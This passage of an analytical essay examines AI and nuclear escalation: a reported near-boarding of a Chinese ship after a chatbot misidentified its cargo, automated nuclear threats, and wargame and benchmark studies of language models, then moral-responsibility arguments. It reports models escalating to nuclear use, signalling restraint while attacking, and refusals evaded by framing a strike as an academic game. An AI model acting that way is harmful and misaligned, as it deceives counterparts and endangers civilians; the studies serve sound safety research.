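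So waiting is risky for a country facing a rival when its forces are vulnerable, and AI may make them more vulnerable. A government confident that its submarines would survive an attack has much less reason to hurry. This comparison counts only harm to the country that strikes. A leader who also counted the people killed on the other side would need far stronger evidence before striking.

### The Chinese cargo ship

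In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on accounts from four people familiar with it.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result as an ordinary intelligence report, so readers saw the mistake in a format they associated with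 conventional intelligence work.

US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. The operation stopped only after someone looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the error. Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials with finding it, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command.

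CNN could not learn what the ship was actually carrying, and The Straits Times adds that its destination is also unclear. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. It is also unclear what prompted the closer look, which matters because a routine check would be more reassuring than a question someone happened to ask.

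One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement about what might have happened. In 2001 a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter killed the Chinese pilot and led to a standoff of nearly two weeks, but not to war. Boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of another war might have ended the same way or much worse. The Americans would have believed they were stopping nuclear contraband. If Beijing knew the cargo was something else, it might have seen the boarding as an unprovoked seizure, which could have led to inadvertent escalation.

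The incident supports the speed argument because armed forces began to act on weak evidence before anyone had tested it. Few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so a chatbot's identification should have counted for little until somebody confirmed it. Passing the report from office to office added no evidence, though each new reader may have assumed that an earlier one had checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, says in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for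 verifying the tools' output.

Yet people caught the mistake by going back to the source material, and they called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship. Aircraft were already flying by then. A single success also cannot show how often such human checks fail, because errors that nobody catches may never be reported in the press.

A cargo ship is slow, and US forces could probably have followed it for hours while somebody reread the intelligence, so the case does not show that machines left people no time. Neglect may explain the near miss as well as speed does. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, made a similar complaint about American targeting in the Iran war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting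 had declined as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. If he is right, having more trained people might have solved the problem, while slowing down the chatbot would not have.

### How speed can help

Supporters of AI in early warning think it could give leaders more time, because software can search sensor data faster than staff can and might alert leaders to an attack sooner and with fewer errors. Amoroso and colleagues call this hope an illusion. Even a system with an excellent record may make a rare mistake, and in nuclear warning one mistake could be catastrophic. Researchers testing such systems with deliberately misleading inputs have found errors that a person would be unlikely to make. The systems are also opaque, so leaders may struggle to learn why an alarm went off. Checking for these problems takes time. If software cut the first assessment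 from eight minutes to one but the extra checks added ten, leaders would have three minutes less than before.

This objection is strong against a government that replaces its present warning system with AI, but weaker against one that keeps its radars and satellites and adds AI as a further check. Leaders already have to verify alarms, and a program that reviewed each one in seconds, using different data, could serve as a second sensor in the table above. Its error rate would be hard to establish, however, because there are no real attacks to test it on. Nobody can be sure that it would detect 99 per cent of attacks, or that the same fault would not cause errors in both the old sensors and the new program.

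Some defences must be automatic because a warship under attack by fast missiles may have only seconds to shoot them down, and a crew that insisted on approving each shot could lose the ship. Such defences can also strengthen leaders' control. A captain who trusts them has less reason to attack a suspicious aircraft early, and a president whose ships survive an attack is under less pressure to retaliate at once. But automatic defences can fire at the wrong aircraft, so the case for automation is strongest for weapons that destroy incoming missiles and weakest for weapons that strike back at whoever launched them.

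A fast battle does not have to lead to a fast war, because a government can take days to decide what to do next even if its ship had to defend itself within seconds. President Kennedy and his advisers spent almost two weeks on the Cuban missile crisis, although the weapons involved could have reached their targets in minutes. In Johnson's Taiwan story, the drones attack the carrier at machine speed, but no machine compels the Pentagon to bomb Yulin afterwards. Still, fast fighting can narrow leaders' choices. A president who learns that a carrier is disabled and thousands of sailors are in danger may find it politically very hard to do nothing, even with plenty of time to think.

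Machine speed is therefore most likely to weaken control when both sides' forces are vulnerable, warning time is short, and their systems can respond to an attack without human approval. In other situations, leaders usually have time to check, and they lose control mainly when they choose not to.

### When leaders want the machine to decide

Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" suggests that leaders might seek to lose control rather than avoid it. An opponent may doubt that any person would start a ruinous war, but a computer does not check whether a launch is irrational unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine might therefore make a nuclear threat more believable, much as a driver playing chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car.

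The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a launch still required a person. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated response system too, because new weapons leave so little time to react.

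Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, he does not mention using nuclear weapons. In the explicit versions, he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning. In some of these, Putin keeps the final decision, while in others an AI system will launch automatically once Russian sensors detect that NATO has used missiles or strike aircraft.

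In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the explicit threats worked better than the vague one. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to the effect. Compared with people who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 per cent against 11 per cent.

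In that experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. They removed it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment involved 117 members of the British Parliament, who are closer to real decisions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a machine would decide, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly either. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or that they would find it easier to explain backing down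 to voters.

These results show a possible but limited temptation to automate. Answering a survey is much easier than deciding whether to defend an ally, and participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system was on and that no secret override existed. Among the public, explicit threats of either type also increased fear of Russia and support for military spending, which could leave Russia worse off later. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They want governments to prepare for rivals that might adopt one, and they suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command.

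Schelling's model shows how reliable the machine would have to be. Suppose it is certain to launch if the opponent crosses the line, and that the threatening country would lose nine times as much in a nuclear war as it would gain if the opponent complied. Switching the machine on is then worthwhile only if the chance that it launches by mistake, before the opponent can comply, is below 10 per cent. That limit reflects only the threatening country's gains and losses, so it would allow a 9 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war.

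## Whether language models recommend escalation

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions about nuclear war, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But leaders who keep that control may still hear a language model's recommendations through their staff. If models tend to recommend escalation, their advice could make a crisis worse even when people make the decisions.

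Researchers have tested whether language models recommend escalation by putting them into imaginary crises and recording what they choose. These tests show how models behave under a particular set of rules, but not whether leaders would follow the advice or whether human advisers would have been more cautious.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design, describes the game as lasting 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model then worked out the consequences. All five models Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated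 in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models.

Such results are harder to interpret when a model acts as referee. Matlin (2026) warns in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a model's words then determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. A referee that described every naval patrol as a provocation could produce escalation even among cautious players.

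In another experiment in 2024, 107 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and researchers had models simulate the players' responses. The people and models agreed on much but also differed significantly. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be.

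An earlier wargame about Taiwan had the opposite result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the human team was at times aggressive in trying to influence China, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more defensive. This was a single exercise, but it shows that models do not always recommend escalation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's experiment attracted the most alarming headlines. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint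 and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. They saw only verbal descriptions, but the software gave each option a numerical value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

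| Model | Reached nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's news release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, repeats the paper's statement that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use. That figure counts every game in which either side reached 450 or more. The options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, so a model that made such a threat counts as having passed 450 even if it never fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases of such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the overall figure is probably close to correct. The figures for single models are less certain, because they may include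 games in which only the opponent fired.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts actions instead of games. By that measure, even the most aggressive model chose an option at 450 or above at most 11 per cent of the time. The two counts can both be right, because an average game had about 31 moves, and even a 5 per cent chance on each move would produce at least one such action in about 80 per cent of games. The count by action better indicates how likely a single piece of advice is to recommend such an option. The count by game matters more in a long crisis, because even one nuclear strike would be catastrophic.

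### Deadlines, concessions and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its highest actions was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, the median was 900. It passed 450 in every one of these games and won six of the eight. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, and its reasoning included the line "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then won the game by launching a limited nuclear strike.

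Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem very restrained. But the deadlines may not explain the whole change, because they came with more extreme scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. One briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that "all options must be considered". Such wording could encourage nuclear use even without a deadline. However, GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when the software did not enforce a deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself had some effect.

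Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give way, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concessions. On each turn, the side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, and the score did not count lives saved. The briefings also warned that backing down or losing would bring disaster. This scoring system would have treated Moscow's 1962 concession over Cuba as a loss. The unused concessions are still a warning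 to anyone who gives a model a narrow goal, but they do not show that models would never advise a real government to compromise.

The software also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one that was up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes (725) in another, and the software turned both into attacks on population centres. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

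The LessWrong critique objects that accidents always made actions more aggressive, never less. The totals count all 46 accidents, across 21 games, as the models' own actions. This is a serious problem for the last column of the table, because GPT-5.2's 14 per cent would be zero if the column counted only deliberate choices. Even so, the accidents could lead to all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated to within three rungs of it. GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "controlled", even though an accident could escalate them after it gave the order.

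The models also made it hard for each other to recognise limits. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but went beyond them in 60 to 70 per cent of cases at higher levels. After an action at 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. Escalation also varied between pairings. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The scenarios differed, which may explain part of the contrast.

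### Where the escalation might come from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models favor escalation because of the texts they learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn mostly from the exaggerations.

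Training texts could plausibly lead models to recommend escalation, but nobody has shown this by training otherwise identical models on different texts. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, and their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, answers the question in its title with "We Don't Know". The remedy depends on the cause. Adding more writing about restraint to the training texts might help if those texts are the cause, but it would do little if the cause is a game that rewards whichever side escalates further.

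### Models as nuclear advisers

Jensen and colleagues gave models a role closer to the one they might have on a real staff. They told each model it was an adviser on nuclear decisions and asked it to recommend one action from a list. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Scale AI built the project with a Washington think tank, and its presentation of the work, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

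In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The first three columns of figures below give the share of answers. The fourth gives the share of prompts on which a model's five answers were identical, and the fifth gives the share on which they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear strike | Five identical answers | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear |
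|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

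The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and almost all of these were threats. Recommending threats is less alarming than recommending strikes, but Schelling stressed that threats carry their own risk.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As a leader in Payne's games, it reached 450 or more in 64 per cent of its appearances. As an adviser, it recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than one answer in 10,000. The first figure covers whole games and the second covers single answers, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap. The scoring, the deadlines and the role of leader probably explain much of it. Results from models playing leaders therefore do not show how likely a model is to advise a nuclear strike.

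The models had to choose from a fixed list of five options, only one of which avoided escalation. They could not recommend asking for more information, consulting allies or approaching the other side privately, as a good adviser might after an uncertain warning of attack. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. But their advice changed less than that suggests. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two reviewers matched 28 of them to the option the model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

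Models that were cautious on one question were not always cautious on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended a nuclear strike, but it recommended against cooperating on arms control in 54 per cent of answers. Every model recommended against a country without nuclear weapons building them in at least 99 per cent of answers.

Small changes in how a question is asked can also affect the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A model's refusal is therefore weak protection, since military staff could get around it by calling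 the problem an exercise.

### Which country is asking

On average, the models recommended nuclear options to North Korea in 31 per cent of answers and to the United States in just under 10 per cent, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. The difference may be justified, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the difference may also reflect bias, if the models are repeating North Korea's reputation for making nuclear threats.

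Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, found a starker difference in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In this informal test, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. The model never struck in 32 runs when the strike's victims would be American, but it struck in 26 of 32 runs when they would be Russian and 27 of 32 when they would be Chinese. When it played the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs, but it never struck when it played China against the United States.

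Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. They did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same company and generation, and the other four companies' models mostly struck whatever the victims' nationality. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how even closely related models behave. These differences also matter for escalation control because leaders need to know how an opponent will react. If a model holds China back from attacking Americans but does not hold the United States back from attacking Chinese civilians, American staff who used it to predict Beijing's response could badly underestimate the danger.

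### Asking only once

A busy commander may ask a model a question only once, so it matters whether the model would give the same answer again. The benchmark ran each escalation prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and no escalation in another.

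Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A commander who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that answer, with a fluent justification and no sign that most runs produce a different recommendation. If ten staffs ask separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets the recommendation to threaten. An officer who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one.

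Leaders can allow for a model that always leans towards force more easily than for one whose advice changes from one run to the next, especially if nobody sees the other runs. Staffs could reduce this problem with little effort by asking the same question many times and reporting how the answers divide. However, consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

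Human experts might be inconsistent too. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their study doesn't show how often a general would give a different recommendation if asked the same question on another day.

### Whether better instructions are enough

Some of this behaviour may be easy to change. Elbaum and Panter reran the eight-country game using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and they tried adding a few sentences to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

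Temperature changes the odds of a model choosing likely words over unlikely ones. If a model gives an option a score of z, the chance of choosing it is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are two options and one scores two points higher, the model picks the lower-scoring option about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 2 per cent at 0.5, and practically never at 0.01.

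| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced it much more, and the model never used nuclear weapons under that instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

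The results show only that careful users can make one small model much less aggressive. That is a good reason not to treat a model's default behaviour as fixed, but larger models may not respond as strongly. Lowering the temperature probably helped because extreme actions were unlikely choices that occasionally came up by chance. If a model's most likely choice were a nuclear threat, a low temperature would make it recommend the threat every time.

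The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered everything could have scored very well. Because one model played all eight countries, every country received the same calming instruction, but a real government cannot write its opponent's instructions. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to escalate.

Instructions can also make models more likely to recommend escalation. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. All of them escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, although the increase for Claude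 Opus 4.7 was tiny. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has some influence over the advice, and the leader who receives the advice may never see the instructions.

### From simulated leaders to real staffs

Some people already use simulations to argue about policy. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, trained a language model on data from a tabletop exercise and used it to simulate conflicts. It reported that using nuclear weapons within a region would not automatically lead to all-out nuclear war. Payne's games offer some support, since all-out war was rare, but opponents also seldom backed down after a nuclear strike. Neither result is good evidence of what people would do because, as Panda and Reddie put it, language models playing wargames provide data on language models. Matlin wants to keep such games out of planning and policy unless their users can present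 a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. Until then, Matlin would use them to look for faults in the models.

Critics of the models also need evidence about human players, because officers playing the same game might recommend a nuclear threat more often than a model that sometimes does so. In the Pentagon war games that Morgan describes, people repeatedly escalated out of control without advice from a language model. League and Dawson likewise want to judge AI players in general against human play rather than perfection.

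The models in these tests are also going out of date. Newer versions may be more or less cautious, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is a reason not to assume either. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, so it could behave differently from the public model it is built on.

There is even less evidence on how people use a model's advice in a crisis. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russia in an imaginary Arctic crisis. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the game was meant to test whether AI could play a convincing adversary, not to assess the attachés' decisions. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes another game that month, which tested whether it was practical for people to work with AI. A direct test would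 put several teams of officers through the same crisis, give only some teams a model's advice, and compare how far each escalated.

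## What moral responsibility requires and whether AI leaves a gap

If a staff followed a language model's advice into a war, people would want to know who was responsible. That question has several meanings, as a case from Iraq shows. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a program that some US units used to choose the safest convoy routes, based on records of attacks and other incidents. One road was so dangerous that convoys stopped using it. It then had no recent attacks on record, so the program came to treat it as one of the safer routes. The program recommended the road to a convoy, and American soldiers died in an attack there.

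### Five senses of responsibility

| Sense | Meaning | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a harm | Contributing to it | The attackers, the program and the order to use the road all contributed |
| Duty of office | Having to see to something because of one's role | Whoever planned the route had to look for a safe one |
| Legal liability | Owing a penalty or compensation under the law | A court could ask whether anyone neglected a legal duty |
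| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for an act or a failure to act | A planner who knew the road's history and kept quiet would deserve it |
| Answerability | Owing an explanation to the people affected | The commander owes the soldiers' families an account of the decision |

Only causal responsibility applies to the program. Miller (2025) points out that even a volcano can be causally responsible for something, but moral responsibility and the duties of an office belong to human beings.

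A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Miller gives the example of a drone crew that correctly judges that a man is planting a roadside bomb. The commander gives the order, and the operator kills the man. Miller holds everyone involved jointly responsible in the moral sense, and presumably praiseworthy, but the army's rules might make the commander alone officially responsible. A government may also owe compensation for a death that was nobody's fault.

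The political theorist Elke Schwarz puts the most weight on answerability. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin verb for pledging something in return. For Schwarz, being responsible means answering to other people, including everyone the use of force affects, and treating them as human beings instead of data points. On this view, an officer who has broken no law may still have a great deal to answer for.

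AI could leave a gap in one kind of responsibility and not in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability (blame), moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). The best-known arguments about AI weapons are mainly about culpability.

### When a person deserves blame

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for what they did only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The demand for meaningful human control over weapons rests on the same two conditions. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) illustrates the conditions with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents.

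Either condition can be met before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash, but did when deciding to drink and drive. Likewise, ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known better. A planner who never asked what the convoy program's records left out could not plead ignorance if one simple question would have exposed the problem. Lukas Filler applies this to commanders in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (May 2026), arguing that those who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. The hard cases are about how much a busy officer can reasonably be expected to find out.

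### Matthias's argument about machines that learn

Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody who meets these conditions:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody does. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, and if it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect.
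3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the things such machines do.

Normally, if a candle burns down a house during proper use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, causing her or him to miss a meeting and a lot of money to be lost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the lift had adjusted its own settings. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work.

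The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from unpredictability. Although the manufacturer could not predict that the lift would strand this executive on this day, it could predict that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody. It could have programmed the lift never to leave anyone waiting more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". For weapons it is close to the main point, because people would want to know why anyone deployed a weapon known to make such mistakes.

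The argument also applies only to machines that keep learning in use. Miller notes that an armed force can stop a weapon from learning during a mission. A system with fixed settings can still surprise its users, but soldiers are using the same system that the testers examined.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

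1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. It is also unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Responsibility also matters in practice because courts cannot enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute.

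The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army has accepted the risk. The more the weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less its actions reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is the obvious person to hold responsible, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, selects its own targets, and its orders influence the selection without determining it. At some level of autonomy, the officer would be taking the blame for a decision that no person made.

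We could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires that it can suffer. Its suffering would also have to matter to us as a person's does, so that we would owe it compensation if we punished it and then found it innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach this point. If one did, it would no longer serve its purpose of sparing soldiers, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

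Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. An army could still insist that the commanding officer take the blame. Sparrow concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to that officer.

### What "autonomous" means

The argument depends on what it means for a weapon to choose. Battaglia distinguishes the autonomy that makes someone a moral agent from the autonomy of a system that can operate by itself. We stop blaming parents for what their grown children do because the children have their own aims and can take the blame themselves. Operating without a pilot does not give a drone aims of its own or make it able to take blame. Wood (2026) goes further and denies that machines decide anything, since they only turn inputs into outputs,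 sometimes unpredictably. If that is right, the bombing of the surrendering soldiers is much more like the stray shell than Sparrow allows.

Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The argument was about weapons becoming more independent, and the comparison with child soldiers is meant to show that something can be out of its commander's control without being a full moral agent. But people normally blame the adults who use child soldiers. Pfaff describes a proposal by Hin-Yan Liu to treat AI weapons similarly and punish those who bring them to the battlefield, however the weapons behave there. An adult who arms a child is clearly to blame for doing so, but it is less clear that they are to blame for each killing as if they had ordered it, so a narrower version of Sparrow's worry remains.

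### Knowingly taking a risk

Miller replies to Sparrow that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. If leaders knew, or should have known, that a weapon might cause unjust deaths and used it anyway, they are morally responsible for those deaths. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This is a good answer to the case of the surrendering soldiers, because an air force already does wrong when it launches a weapon that could decide, for its own reasons, to kill prisoners.

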